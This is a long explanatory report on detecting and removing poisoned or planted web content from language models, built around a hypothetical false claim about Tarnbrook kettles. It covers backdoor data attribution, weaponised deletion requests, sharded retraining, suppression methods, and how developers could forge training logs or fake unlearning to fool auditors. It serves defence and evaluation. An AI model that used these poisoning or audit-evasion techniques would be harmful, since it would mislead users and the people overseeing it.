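Here $g_q$ is the gradient for the false answer and $g_i$ is the gradient for document $i$. The brackets combine them as in the Gaussian noise test. A large positive $s_i$ means a training step on the document would also make the false answer more likely, so $s_i$ can identify a paraphrase that shares few words with the answer.

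Storage is a serious problem. Ran and colleagues calculate that storing the gradients of a seven-billion-parameter model for 10,000 documents would take about 140 terabytes. At that rate, a billion documents would take 14 million terabytes. Their method, RISE, reduces the storage needed by using only the model's output layer and compressing the result.

In a test on 5,000 fine-tuning examples, 438 of which were backdoor examples, RISE scored above 0.99 on a measure where guessing scores about 0.09 and a perfect ranking scores 1. Matching by words scored about 0.27, and comparing embeddings scored between 0.30 and 0.41. *Where Did It Go Wrong?* (2025) reports nearly perfect results for another method on a similar pool with 5% of the examples poisoned, and poor results for methods based on ordinary gradients.

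Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) argue in *Which Influence Are We Estimating?* that poor results may come from asking the wrong question. They fine-tuned Qwen3-8B, an open-weight model from Alibaba, on 5,000 science questions. About 500 of these examples taught it to give a wrong answer when a trigger appeared in a certain context. They ranked the examples with different methods and, for each ranking, removed the top 500 and retrained the model.

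| How the researchers chose 500 examples to remove | Share of the poison found | Trigger success after retraining |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 10.5% | 80.9% |
| One gradient comparison, based on the wrong answer | 22.3% | 79.5% |
| TracIn, based on the whole reply | 50.3% | 56.3% |
| TracIn, based on the wrong answer's lead over the alternatives | 74.7% | 5.1% |
| TracIn, based on the wrong answer alone | 84.3% | 5.3% |
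| With perfect knowledge of the poison | 100% | 5.0% |

TracIn adds up gradient comparisons from several points during training. It worked much better when the researchers applied it to only the wrong answer than to the whole reply, which was mostly explanation. The figures for the whole reply are averages of three runs that differed widely.

For Li and colleagues, finding 75% of the poison was as good as finding all of it, which seems to contradict Goel and colleagues' result that even 80% was not enough. One possible reason is that Li and colleagues' training data also included correct answers to examples with the trigger in other contexts, which may have competed with the leftover poison. Whatever the explanation, the share a developer has to find depends on the attack and on the rest of the data.

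Finding the planted documents also depends on having a method that works well on the developer's model. The best version of TracIn found about 80% of the poison in Google's Gemma-2-9B but only 47% in Llama-3.1-8B. The developer also has to know how to provoke the bad behaviour. When the researchers left the trigger out of the question, the score for TracIn's ranking on Qwen fell from 0.87 to 0.31. This matters less for the kettle page, because anyone can ask about Tarnbrook kettles.

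A detector with high precision can also miss many poisoned examples. In tests on models that summarise text, *Detect, Unlearn, Restore* reports a detection precision of 92.6%, which means nearly all the flagged examples were poisoned. Precision doesn't measure how many poisoned examples went unflagged.

All of these influence tests used fairly small fine-tuning datasets in which a large share of the data was poisoned. In a pretraining dataset of a billion documents with 500 planted pages, a method that wrongly flagged only 0.1% of clean documents would produce a million false alarms. A text search can first reduce the number of documents to check. If only 3,000 documents mention Tarnbrook, the same error rate gives about three false alarms. This doesn't work for an unknown trigger, because there is no name to search for.

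Developers can find further leads in a chatbot's retrieval index. *Tracing Target Answers in Poisoned Retrieval Corpora via Token Influence Attribution* (2026) presents a method that examines the documents a chatbot retrieved for a question and tries to identify the answer the attacker wanted. It detected over 90% of attacks for nearly every model tested, and the figure stayed above 80% with settings that balanced detection against false alarms. A developer could then search the training data for pages that promote the same answer, though this only uncovers attacks on questions that someone has asked.

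### Deletion requests that cause harm

Deleting data can activate a hidden effect, as Di, Douglas and colleagues showed in *Hidden Poison* (2023). In their experiments on image classifiers, an attacker contributes two sets of examples whose effects cancel out, so the trained model behaves normally. When the attacker wants the hidden effect to appear, they ask the developer to delete one set, and the other takes effect once the developer complies.

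The attack worked even when the developer retrained the model from scratch. Better unlearning methods would not prevent it, because exact removal produces the model the attacker wanted. Other researchers have since found a defence against the kind of poison used, but Di and colleagues point out that the same approach could work with other kinds.

In a cruder version that needs no technical skill, a rival manufacturer could report honest pages about Tarnbrook kettles as planted and ask for their removal. If the developer agreed, the next round of training would include fewer honest pages to counter the false ones about lead. Gradient ascent could make things worse, because it would train the model against the honest pages. Ren and colleagues cite research showing that people can design the text in an unlearning request to damage the model. Attackers can also waste a developer's computing power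 with requests that force it to retrain far more often than normal.

Developers therefore need to treat a removal request as a proposed change to the model. They can confirm that the documents are in the training data, look for related documents from the same source, and consider the whole group before deleting part of it. They can also compare the model's answers before and after the deletion, including answers on subjects that the request doesn't mention. Privacy requests are harder, because the law may require developers to delete someone's data even if they doubt that person's motives. Testing also has limits. The attack in *Hidden Poison* changed the model's answer for one chosen picture but left its general accuracy much the same, so a developer who doesn't know which picture to check could easily miss it.

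## Can a developer retrain, roll back or block the answer instead?

The surest way to remove the kettle page's influence is to train a new model from scratch on data that excludes every copy of the page. For a leading model this could cost hundreds of millions of dollars, so no developer is likely to do it for the kettle page. Cheaper methods can give the same guarantee, but the developer has to prepare for them before training, and they save little when planted pages are scattered through the data. A developer is much more likely to correct or block the answer now and leave the page out of its next model's training data, which is often enough for a false claim about a product.

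### Retraining without the pages

A new model can't learn from a document that isn't in its training data. Retraining without the planted documents therefore removes even effects that nobody has noticed, such as a backdoor with an unknown trigger, but only those that came from documents the developer excluded. The developer also has to start from fresh weights and repeat all the later fine-tuning.

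Epoch AI, a nonprofit research institute, estimates that training xAI's Grok 4, released in 2025, cost $490 million. Epoch multiplied 246 million hours on Nvidia H100 chips by a rental price of about $2 an hour. A second method, based on the purchase price of the chips and the electricity they used, gave the same total. But both methods use the same estimate of chip-hours, which relies on vague public statements by xAI, so their agreement is little evidence that the chip-hour estimate is right.

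In September 2026, Epoch AI still listed Grok 4's training run as the largest known. Today's leading models may well have cost more to train, since the computing used to train such models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. Epoch AI had earlier forecast that the largest runs would cost over a billion dollars by 2027.

Retraining a model costs much less than developing it did. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing for research and development in 2024, of which about $500 million went on the final training runs of the models it released. Most of the rest paid for experiments and other research, which a developer wouldn't have to repeat to leave out some web pages.

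The largest companies could afford to retrain a model occasionally. According to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*, Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, about 20 times the estimated cost of training Grok 4. A dangerous backdoor might justify the expense, but a company couldn't retrain for every complaint. Even with 200,000 H100s running nonstop, 246 million chip-hours would take 51 days, during which the company couldn't use those chips for its next model.

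Small models cost less to retrain. Shi, Bhagia and colleagues (2025) pretrained a seven-billion-parameter model for *FlexOlmo* in three days on 512 H100s. Repeating that would cost about $74,000 at $2 per GPU-hour.

### Splitting the data before training

*Machine Unlearning* (Bourtoule, Chandrasekaran and colleagues, 2019) introduces SISA (sharded, isolated, sliced and aggregated) training, which lets a developer retrain only part of a system.

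The developer divides the training data into equal parts called shards and trains a separate model on each. These models exchange no information during training, so a document can influence only the model trained on its shard. When a user asks a question, the software combines the answers from all the models, for example by majority vote.

Each shard is also divided into slices. The developer trains the shard's model on the first slice and saves a checkpoint, which is a copy of the model's weights. It then trains on the first two slices, saves another checkpoint, and keeps adding slices this way until it has used the whole shard. If the kettle page is in the third slice of shard 7, the developer deletes it, loads the checkpoint saved after the second slice, and repeats the training from there. The other shards' models don't change because they weren't trained on the page. The removal is exact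 because no part of the new system has been trained on it.

With 20 equal shards, removing one page means retraining at most one-twentieth of the system. The saving shrinks quickly if the developer has to remove many pages at once. When $K$ pages are scattered at random over $S$ shards, the average share of the shards that contain at least one of them is

$$1 - \left(1 - \frac{1}{S}\right)^K$$

For 20 shards, and ignoring the extra saving from slices, this gives:

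| Planted pages to remove | Average number of shards to retrain | Share of full retraining |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 5% |
| 5 | 4.5 | 23% |
| 20 | 12.8 | 64% |
| 60 | 19.1 | 95% |
| 250 | 20 | 100% |

Bourtoule and colleagues found that sharding stopped saving time at about three deletion requests per shard, or 60 requests for 20 shards. *Efficient Knowledge Deletion from Trained Models through Layer-wise Partial Machine Unlearning* (2024) also lists deletion requests affecting several shards at once as a limitation of SISA.

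Slices don't help much either. They make retraining at most 1.5 times faster on average when the developer removes a single page at a random position. If there are many pages to remove, at least one is likely to be in an early slice, so the developer has to repeat almost all of the training.

SISA therefore works well for the problem it was designed for, where individuals occasionally ask a company to delete their personal data. Each request concerns a few records, and the company can handle it by retraining one shard. If someone plants 500 pages on unrelated websites, the company has 500 pages to delete at once, and a random split will almost certainly have put some of them in every shard.

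A developer could reduce this problem by grouping documents it may later have to delete together. Bourtoule and colleagues suggest putting data from users who are likely to request deletion into its own small shards. For planted content, the developer might keep each website's pages in one shard, with any near-duplicates from other sites. This would work well for a single spam site but not for comments on hundreds of sites. Grouping by subject would put all the kettle pages in one shard, but then 19 of the 20 models would learn very little about kettles and couldn't outvote the one that had learned the false claim.

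Random sharding might, however, stop some attacks before anyone asks for a removal. In Souly and colleagues' experiment, 250 documents were enough to create a backdoor. Spread randomly across 20 shards, they would come to only about 12 or 13 per shard. If the same threshold applied to each shard's model, an attacker would need thousands of documents to affect most of the models. This is an inference, because Bourtoule and colleagues didn't test SISA against poisoning. They left it out because they considered their guarantee much stricter than a defence against poisoning needs.

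SISA's main drawback is that each model learns from much less data. With 20 shards of 50 slices each, Bourtoule and colleagues made retraining 4.63 times faster on a set of shopping records and 2.45 times faster on pictures of house numbers, and lost less than two percentage points of accuracy. On ImageNet, a much harder set of pictures in 1,000 classes, retraining was only 1.36 times faster, and the share of pictures whose right label was among the system's five best guesses fell by more than 19 percentage points.

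In another experiment, they recovered most of this accuracy by starting every shard's model from one already trained on other pictures. But the guarantee doesn't cover this shared starting model, so any poisoned data it trained on would affect every shard. A chatbot would have the same weakness if its developer used SISA only for fine-tuning, because most web pages enter during pretraining. Using SISA for pretraining as well would mean training 20 language models, each on a twentieth of the text, and running all of them for every answer.

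A more recent paper, *Machine Unlearning for Class Removal through SISA-based Deep Neural Network Architectures* (2026), adapts SISA to remove whole classes of pictures from image classifiers. This is closer to removing mass-planted content than deleting a single item is, since pictures of one class can be in every shard.

An attacker can also try to make removal take more computation. *Hard to Forget* (Marchant, Rubinstein and Alfeld, 2022) studied a fast removal method for simple models that falls back on full retraining when its estimated error gets too large. In one test, the method handled about 132 ordinary deletions before it had to retrain, but only about eight when the attacker had designed the deleted examples to trigger retraining.

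### Going back to a checkpoint

Developers also save checkpoints when they train an ordinary, undivided model. If the kettle page first appeared 70% of the way through training, the developer can load the last checkpoint from before that point and repeat the rest of training without the page. The earlier weights can't contain anything from the page, so this is as reliable as full retraining. The developer needs to have kept the checkpoint and a record of when each document was used in training. The page's publication date doesn't show when it was used, because training software normally shuffles old and new documents together.

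As with SISA, the saving depends on how many documents the developer has to remove. It has to go back to before the first of them. If $n$ documents are at random positions in the training order, the share of training to repeat is on average

$$\frac{n}{n+1}$$

On average, a developer who rolls back a model would have to repeat half of its training to remove one document, 90% to remove nine and 99.6% to remove 260, the number that reached the training set in the earlier example of planted comments. Removing all 260 would therefore take almost as much training as starting again.

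A developer might remove only the documents that the model saw late in training, which Wei and colleagues found that models memorise best. Rolling the model back and repeating the last quarter of training without them would take three-quarters less computation than full retraining, and would remove the documents most likely to matter. But this would not be exact removal, and a backdoor planted early in training might still work.

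Rollback is easiest when the poisoned data entered during fine-tuning. The developer can return to the pretrained model and repeat only the fine-tuning, which usually takes a small fraction of the computing that pretraining does. The developer can also bring back an older model while preparing a replacement. If the older model's training data was collected before anyone published the kettle page, its weights can't contain the page's claim, though the model could still find the claim through web search.

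### Dropping a module

FlexOlmo is a language model built so that its operator can switch off what it learned from particular datasets. In this mixture-of-experts model, many layers contain several alternative blocks of weights, called experts, and a router that selects which experts process each token.

To build it, Shi and colleagues first trained a public model on general web text. They then trained a separate expert on each of seven other datasets: news, creative writing, program code, academic papers, educational texts, mathematics and Reddit posts. They kept the public model's weights fixed while training each expert, so all the experts learned to work with the same model. The finished model has 37 billion parameters.

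Everything the model learned directly from the news dataset is in the news expert and its entry in the router. If the operator deletes both, the model stops using that dataset without further training. Shi and colleagues tried this and found that the model got worse at writing news but performed about as well as before on unrelated tasks.

The guarantee is strongest if the developer skips the optional step of tuning the router after combining the experts. This step uses public text chosen to resemble each private dataset, and it adjusts the router's entries for all the experts together, so an expert could still have a slight indirect influence after it is removed.

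Planted web pages are harder to remove from FlexOlmo than licensed news or private records. The public model trained on a trillion tokens of text from Common Crawl, and the operator can't drop it because all the experts depend on it. The kettle page would most likely be in that text. Each expert started as a copy of weights from the public model, so the page could affect all eight parts. To remove it exactly, the developer would have to retrain the public model and then every expert.

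A story planted on Reddit, like the one about Trump and rabies, would be easier to remove if it appeared only in the Reddit dataset. The operator could immediately drop the expert trained on that dataset, then train a new one without the story. Each expert trained on 50 billion tokens, a twentieth as many as the public model, so replacing one would take much less computation than starting over.

A future developer could make better use of this design by training the shared model on carefully checked sources and putting the open web into separate modules. The shared model would have to be good enough to support the modules, but checked text is scarce compared with the whole web. The design also lowers quality somewhat. In a smaller test with four datasets, FlexOlmo scored 47.8 on average, compared with 51.5 for a model trained on all the data together, although that model used twice as much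 computing.

### Waiting for the next model

Developers replace their models regularly anyway, so the cheapest way to get a retrained model is to remove the kettle page from the training data and wait for the next one. That training run covers every deletion request received since the previous run. Until the new model is released, users may keep hearing that Tarnbrook kettles leach lead.

The new model will be free of the page's influence only if the developer also removes the page from any old crawl snapshots it uses and doesn't reuse the old model's weights. Text written by the old model is harder to control. Developers increasingly train on AI-written text, and Denain and Wu list generating it as an ordinary research cost. If the developer has its current model write 10,000 shopping guides as training material, some may advise against Tarnbrook kettles without repeating a sentence from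 the blog or mentioning lead, so a search for copies of the page would not find them. People also publish chatbot text online, where the next crawl can pick it up.

There is some evidence that traits pass between models in this way. GLM-5, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai, often identifies itself as Claude, Anthropic's model. Denain and Wu suggest that Z.ai may have trained GLM-5 on Claude's answers, or that the model may have learned the name from AI-written text on the web. They consider this case weak evidence of deliberate copying. The uncertainty matters less for planted content, because the kettle claim could pass between models either way.

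A developer can reduce this risk by applying the same filters to AI-written text as to web pages and by searching that text for the claim. It can also avoid using a model to write about a subject the model is known to get wrong. If the developer recorded which model wrote each training document, it can leave out everything written by a model that repeated the claim.

### Changing the answer instead

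A developer that can't wait can change what the chatbot tells people about the kettle. The methods below are all forms of suppression.

| Method | What happens to the kettle claim | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Corrective training | Further training on accurate answers makes the claim less likely | The model may still act on the claim in other situations |
| Model editing | A targeted change to the weights replaces the claim with another statement | Related statements may not change with it |
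| Trained refusal | The model learns to reply that it doesn't know | It may also withhold true safety information |
| Output filter | Software checks each answer and blocks or replaces the claim | The weights don't change, and the filter covers only the operator's own service |
| Correct source | The system gives the model a reliable page together with the question | The model has to receive the page and rely on it |

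These methods take much less computation than retraining. Bouger and colleagues stopped two pretrained backdoors with only 20 training steps, and an operator can add a filter or a source without any training. The operator can also easily remove a filter if the story turns out to be true.

With model editing, which looks like the most precise method, the developer must decide how far the correction should reach. *Position*, the 2026 essay on the term "machine unlearning", gives the example of making a model forget that Paris is the capital of France. The developer would have to decide whether the model should also stop saying that the Eiffel Tower is in the capital. In the kettle's case, the model may have inferred from the false claim about lead that Tarnbrook recalled its products or that its kettles are unsafe for children. Editing the claim about lead might leave those inferences in place.

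A filter can also block too much. If it stops every answer that mentions both "Tarnbrook" and "lead", it will block an explanation that the story was a hoax. It would also block a warning if a laboratory later found lead in one of the company's kettles. Someone therefore has to review such a rule from time to time.

Giving the model a correct source avoids some of these problems. When a question mentions Tarnbrook, the system could fetch a safety regulator's test results and pass them to the model. The user then gets a link to check, and the answer can change when the regulator publishes new results. This doesn't help if no independent organisation has tested the kettle, which is quite likely for a small brand.

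### Does removal matter if the answer is right?

*Position* argues that researchers should use "machine unlearning" only for removing the influence of specified training examples, judged against a model retrained without them. It classes editing, refusals and filters as ways of controlling behaviour. Many researchers present gradient ascent as an unlearning method, but *Position* classes it as behaviour control too, because making a text less likely doesn't generally produce the model that retraining would have produced.

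The essay mainly criticizes people for claiming one thing and measuring another. TOFU, a widely used unlearning benchmark, originally compared the altered model with a retrained one. Some later studies left out the retrained model and counted unlearning as successful if the altered model no longer gave the original answers. A model that refuses every question about Tarnbrook gets a perfect score on that measure. A retrained model would do worse, because it could still correctly say that Tarnbrook makes kettles.

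*Position* also considers the view that it is enough for the chatbot not to give the answer. The harm often comes from what users see, and then a developer has good reason to care mainly about the chatbot's behaviour. Retraining may not even produce the behaviour people want, because the new model might make up a different defect. *Position* accepts both points but argues that these are requests for a certain behaviour and that developers should describe them that way.

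That seems right as a matter of honesty, but the kettle's manufacturer can still choose suppression. The company wants people to stop hearing a false claim and has little reason to care if the weights match those of a hypothetical model. The claim is known and concerns one product, so the operator can write and test a correction. If the choice is between a corrected answer this week and exact removal in a model due next year, the manufacturer should ask for the corrected answer and also ask that the page be left out of the next model.

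Suppression works much less well against a backdoor whose trigger nobody knows, because there is no particular question or answer to correct. It also works poorly for open-weight models, since neither a filter nor an edit reaches the copies people have already downloaded. Changes to the weights may not be permanent either. *Position* cites research in which ordinary fine-tuning, or compressing a model to cut its running costs, brought back information that researchers had thought was gone.

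In the hardest cases, a model acts on the claim without stating it. Suppose someone asks a shopping agent to choose five kettles. The agent leaves out Tarnbrook because its model still associates the brand with danger, but it doesn't give a reason. A filter that looks for statements about lead has nothing to block, and the customer doesn't know that the agent considered Tarnbrook.

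## How could an outsider check a claim that content has been removed?

An outsider can confirm that a page is gone from the live web or a public archive. Outsiders normally can't see the company records that hold the best evidence of removal from a chatbot's index, a developer's training data or a model's weights. Questioning a chatbot can reveal that a removal failed, but even a thorough test can't prove that it worked.

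### Evidence for each kind of claim

If a company tells the manufacturer of the Tarnbrook kettle that it has "removed" the page about lead, the company could mean any of five things.

| Claim | Evidence that would support it | Who has access to that evidence |
|---|---|---|
| The page is gone | The address returns a 404 or 410 on several days and from more than one network | Anyone |
| The index entry is gone | Searches for the address and for distinctive sentences find nothing, and the operator's records show that it deleted every passage, embedding and cached copy | Anyone can search; only the operator can inspect the index and caches |
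| The archive record is gone | The WARC file and the matching text file no longer contain the page | Anyone, for Common Crawl; only the company, for a private crawl |
| The document was left out of training | A complete list of training documents, and evidence that the developer trained this model on that list and nothing else | The developer; anyone, for the few models with open data and training records |
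| Its influence is gone | A record of training from fresh weights without the document, or a close match with a retrained reference | The developer and any auditor it admits |

Even the easy checks can mislead. A server can send a 404 to human visitors and the old page to crawlers. Microsoft's Copilot could still read cached copies after the public had lost access to them. A "no captures" result from Common Crawl means only that its index lists no copy, and its files may still contain one. The manufacturer could check the files themselves by using an old copy of the index to fetch the page's bytes and see whether they still contain the story.

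A model released before the kettle page was published can't have trained on it. For a later model, the manufacturer needs the list of documents used in training. Ren and colleagues note that the EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a detailed summary of their training data, but a summary is unlikely to mention one blog post. An open dataset is much better because anyone can search it for "Tarnbrook", though the developer still has to show that it added nothing else before training.

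### Why asking the chatbot proves little

The obvious check is to ask the chatbot whether Tarnbrook kettles leach lead. One reassuring answer is weak evidence because chatbots choose their words partly at random, and rewording a question changes the odds. If a chatbot makes the claim in a share $p$ of its answers, the chance that $n$ independent answers all leave it out is

$$(1-p)^n$$

If $p$ is 2%, there is about an 82% chance that ten answers in a row will all omit the claim. The manufacturer would need 149 answers to bring the chance that all of them omit it below 5%. A 2% rate still matters because one in 50 customers who ask about the kettle will hear about lead.

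The date of each test also matters because the operator may have updated the model, the search index or its hidden instructions to the chatbot between tests. A better answer in May than in March may therefore have nothing to do with the removal request.

If search is on, the tester also can't tell whether an answer came from the weights or from a web page. A model that learned the false claim may still answer correctly because the search found a newer article debunking it. The corrected answers about bixonimania, for example, may be due to press coverage rather than the takedown of the papers. The chatbot may also say nothing about lead because a filter blocks the subject, even though the claim is still in the weights.

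Asking the chatbot whether it trained on the page is even less useful. The model has no list of its training documents, so it can easily make up a plausible answer.

### A better test

A better test starts by switching off web search, memory and connected documents, usually through the developer's API. With an open-weight model, the tester can run the weights on their own computer and be sure that there is no search or hidden filter.

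The tester then writes perhaps 100 questions and asks each one 20 times. Some should ask directly about lead, and others should let the model use the claim unprompted, for example by asking which of five kettles to buy for a family with a baby. The tester also asks the same questions about an invented brand that nobody has written about, and puts both sets of questions to a comparison model. The ideal comparison is a retrained reference, but outsiders almost never have one. Reasonable substitutes are the version from before the removal or a similar model whose training ended before the page appeared.

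In a hypothetical test, the old model mentions lead in 410 of 2,000 answers about Tarnbrook, and the new one does so in 12. If the new model also mentions lead in 11 of 2,000 answers about the invented brand, the 12 are probably ordinary caution about kettles. If it instead mentions lead in none of its answers about Tarnbrook but in 11 about the invented brand, the tester should suspect suppression, because the model seems to treat the name Tarnbrook specially.

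When a test finds no cases in $n$ independent answers, the true rate is below about $3/n$ with 95% confidence. For 2,000 answers, that limit is 0.15%. But repeated answers to the same question tend to be similar. If the 2,000 answers came from 100 questions, and the answers to each question always agreed, the test would give only 100 independent results and the limit would be 3%. Adding questions is therefore usually more informative than repeating them.

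If the interface shows probabilities, they provide further evidence. Ren and colleagues warn that tests which record only a model's most likely answer can understate what it retains, because a model may give a supposedly forgotten answer a high probability without ever outputting it. The tester could compare the probability of "lead" after "the Tarnbrook kettle leaches" with its probability after the same words with another brand.

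Even this test can't rule out a backdoor whose trigger nobody has tried, or show which documents caused an answer. It also covers only the version of the model available that day. The Gaussian noise test can measure a trace more precisely, but only if the experimenter added the noise before training.

### When a test supplies the answer

Researchers often check unlearning by trying to bring the forgotten material back. They train the altered model a little further, or use software to search for an input that makes the model give the old answers. If the answers return, the researchers conclude that the model had only suppressed them. Feng, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive*, found that these tests can themselves produce the result they are meant to detect.

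One of their experiments used TOFU, a benchmark of questions about invented authors. The researchers wrote 2,000 multiple-choice questions about the 200 authors and trained Phi-1.5, a small model, on 100, 200 or 500 of them. Phi-1.5 came out before TOFU existed, so it had no knowledge of these authors to recover. Its accuracy on the remaining questions still rose significantly, which means the questions contain patterns that help a model guess. A tester who saw the same rise in a model altered to remove content could easily mistake it for recovered knowledge.

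Another experiment concerned a string of 100 tokens that software had optimised to recover answers to a set of nearly 1,300 biology questions. Each question has four options, so its answer takes two bits to record. With the string, an altered model got about 55% right. Feng and colleagues compared the information in those answers with the most that the string could hold, given a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens:

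$$1{,}300 \times 2 \times 0.55 \approx 1{,}430 \text{ bits} \qquad\qquad 100 \times \log_2 32{,}000 \approx 1{,}500 \text{ bits}$$

The string was therefore long enough to contain the answers, but that alone doesn't show that it did, particularly as the software had worked from fewer than ten of the questions. So the researchers trained a copy of a small Llama model until it had memorised the test, and used that copy to build a new string from seven questions. When they gave this string to the original model, which had not had that training, its score rose from 39.9% to 53.8%. The string may have carried answers, or it may just have made the model better at multiple-choice tests. Either way, the higher score was not evidence that unlearning had failed, because nobody had tried to make this model forget anything.

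The format of the answers also changed the results. With an optimised string, an altered model scored 53.9% when the researchers checked which letter, from A to D, had the highest probability, but 26.3% when it had to write out its answer. In a third set of tests, the researchers measured the shortest prompt that produced the correct answer. Two unlearning methods made the answers harder to obtain when the researchers checked the letters, but one of them made the answers easier to obtain than before unlearning when the models wrote them out.

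Feng and colleagues recommend that testers report how much information a test could add and try several answer formats. If a model still reproduces a memorised text after unlearning, they would treat that as proof that the unlearning failed, but they would treat the text's absence as inconclusive. They tested only a few unlearning methods on academic benchmarks, so their results show that the flaws exist but not how common they are.

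A tester could easily make the same mistake with the kettle. If the tester writes "As the laboratory report confirmed, the Tarnbrook kettle leaches" and the model continues with "lead", it may have done so mainly because of the prompt's wording. Giving the same prompt to a model that was not trained on the page would show how much the wording contributed.

### How forgotten material comes back

Flawed tests don't account for all the evidence that further training or compression can bring forgotten material back. Ren and colleagues review research in which a small amount of harmless training brought it back, in some cases even when the training text consisted of unrelated facts.

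One explanation is that the altered model learns to recognise the forbidden subject and respond as if it had no information about it. Ren and colleagues describe an experiment that compared how models internally represent three kinds of TOFU questions: those they should forget, those they should keep and those they had never seen. If unlearning had removed the content, the model should represent the forgotten questions like the unseen ones. Instead, the forgotten questions formed a cluster far from both other kinds. Adding a forgotten question to an ordinary one also made the model worse at answering the ordinary one.

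The manufacturer could therefore also ask a chatbot the same question about descaling kettles with and without a mention of Tarnbrook. If it answers well without the mention but evasively with it, its developer has probably suppressed the subject of Tarnbrook.

Xu and colleagues recommend keeping a recovery test fair by giving the reference model the same further training or compression as the altered one. If the kettle claim then appears in both models, the procedure probably introduced it, but if it appears only in the altered model, it was probably never removed.

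### Why the weights can't settle it

An outsider with full access to the weights still couldn't prove which documents the developer had used. *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning* (Thudi, Jia and colleagues, 2021) shows that different datasets can produce the same model.

This is possible because each training step depends only on the average gradient of its batch. Suppose a batch contains two pages, the kettle page with a gradient of 6 for one weight and another page with a gradient of 2, so the average is 4. Two clean pages with gradients of 3 and 5 also average 4, so they would change that weight by the same amount. Matching every weight at once is much harder, but Thudi and colleagues found close matches for standard models and datasets by drawing many random batches and keeping the closest one.

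A dishonest developer could leave its model unchanged and forge a training log in which clean batches replace those that contained the kettle page. A verifier who repeated the logged steps would get almost the same weights as the developer's. The verifier has to tolerate small differences because computers round numbers differently, even when a log is true. If the page was used only once, the developer would have to forge only one step.

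Thudi and colleagues conclude that comparing weights can never prove unlearning. They argue that a developer can at most show that it followed a particular procedure, and only if outsiders can audit that procedure.

*Verification of Machine Unlearning is Fragile* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) tested two ways to cheat such an audit, using small image classifiers. In the first, the developer retrains without the deleted pictures but replaces each one with the most similar remaining picture. The log is accurate, so it passes even an exact check. The method also passes a test in which the pictures' owners mark them with a trigger beforehand and later check whether the trigger still works. In most cases, though, the resulting models did about as well on the deleted pictures as honestly retrained models did, so they probably didn't retain much.

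In the second method, the developer rewrites the old log, which takes far less time than retraining. These models did almost as well on the deleted pictures as the original models. They retained the most deleted content, but the trigger test detected them more easily than models made with the first method.

That is mildly encouraging for checking whether a backdoor has been removed, because the attacker's trigger can serve as the marker once someone has discovered it. But the kettle's manufacturer had no chance to mark the page before crawlers copied it.

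A verifier who looks only at outputs is even easier to fool. *Rethinking the Verification of Machine Unlearning* (Zhou, Zhu and Liu, 2026) describes an experiment that faked the removal of pictures from a classifier. A filter detected the pictures that the classifier was supposed to forget and returned the kind of answer the classifier would give for pictures it had never seen. When the request covered a whole class of pictures, the researchers changed only the classifier's final layer. Output-based checks accepted about 97% of these fakes.

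Zhou and colleagues propose comparing the model's internal calculations before and after the supposed removal. Their method looks for changes that affect the deleted pictures more than similar pictures the model should keep, and it rejected more than 99% of the fake removals. The verifier has to run both versions, see their internal calculations, and trust that the software reports them accurately. An internal change shows only that the developer altered how the model handles the deleted pictures, and the model could still differ from one retrained without them.

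### Logs, proofs and audits

If neither outputs nor weights are enough, the developer has to give evidence about the training process itself. Researchers have proposed several forms of it:

| Method | What it can establish | Main cost | What outsiders must still trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training log | The recorded steps lead to the recorded weights | Storing many checkpoints and repeating some of the training | That the developer really used the documents in the log |
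| Trusted hardware | A particular program ran on particular data | Limited memory for large models | The chip's maker, and that no other training took place |
| Cryptographic proof | The developer followed a stated procedure | Large proofs, heavy computation and delays | That the stated procedure covers the right data and model |
| Third-party audit | An independent body inspected the process | Skilled staff and access to trade secrets | The auditor's competence and independence |

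A developer can make a log harder to falsify with a hash chain, one of the techniques in *Towards Reliable Forgetting* (2025), a survey of verification methods. The fingerprint of each new entry also depends on the fingerprint before it:

$$h_t = H(h_{t-1}, e_t)$$

Here $e_t$ is entry number $t$ and $H$ is the hash function. Changing an old entry changes every later fingerprint. If the developer publishes the final fingerprint when training ends, it can't replace a batch undetected after the kettle's manufacturer complains. But the chain doesn't show that the log was accurate when the developer wrote it.

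An auditor can test the log's accuracy by repeating some of the training steps, though random checks are a poor way to find one page. If training took a million steps and the developer hid the kettle page in one of them, an auditor who repeated 1,000 random steps would have a 0.1% chance of finding it. Searching the full list of logged documents takes much less computation. Repeating steps is more useful for catching a developer whose log is false throughout.

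A zero-knowledge proof lets a developer convince a verifier that a statement about a computation is true without revealing the data or the weights. *zkUnlearner* (2025) presents a scheme that uses these proofs for unlearning. It assumes the developer wants a good model and has no reason to damage it, while people who request deletions may be malicious.

*Towards Verifiable Federated Unlearning* (2025), which covers models that several parties train together, lists the size of the proofs, the communication they require and the delays they cause as serious obstacles for large models. Trusted hardware, which runs a program in a sealed part of a chip and certifies what ran there, is much faster, but according to the paper, most of these sealed areas have too little memory for a large model.

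A valid proof can also be too narrow. A developer might prove that its training data did not contain a particular file, even though the data contained three paraphrases of the same story.

An audit can go further, because a person can ask for the paraphrases too. *TrustErase* (2026) describes a design in which an outside authority carries out the initial training, gives secret keys to the companies that run the model, and later compares the model's behaviour with a reference. Outsiders have to trust the authority instead of the developer. Leading developers are unlikely to hand over such an expensive training run. A more realistic audit would give an independent team access to the training data and logs, and let the team confirm by hash that the model it examined is the one the public is using.

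### Checking the whole system

Most of these methods concern a single model, whereas the manufacturer's customers use a system that may also include a search index, caches and saved notes. Xu and colleagues propose a framework for checking such a system. It starts by fixing what has to go and what has to stay, and which parts of the system the request covers. The operator then records where the content is and what it changed, and claims only what its tests support. Xu and colleagues sort the evidence into six kinds, which for the kettle page would answer these questions:

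| Kind of evidence | Question about the kettle page |
|---|---|
| Efficacy | Has the claim about lead stopped affecting answers and recommendations? |
| Specificity | Does the system still give correct information about Tarnbrook and about lead in other kettles? |
| Utility | Does it work as well as before on other tasks? |
| Robustness | Does the claim stay away when someone deliberately tries to recover it? |
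| Persistence | Does it stay away after updates? |
| Completeness | Did the operator check every place where the claim could survive? |

Researchers have tested the last two much less than the others. Xu and colleagues compared nine studies in detail and found only partial tests of persistence in three and none in the other six. Their main finding is that tests of a model don't show that the content has been removed from the stores around the model, or that it will stay away after later updates.

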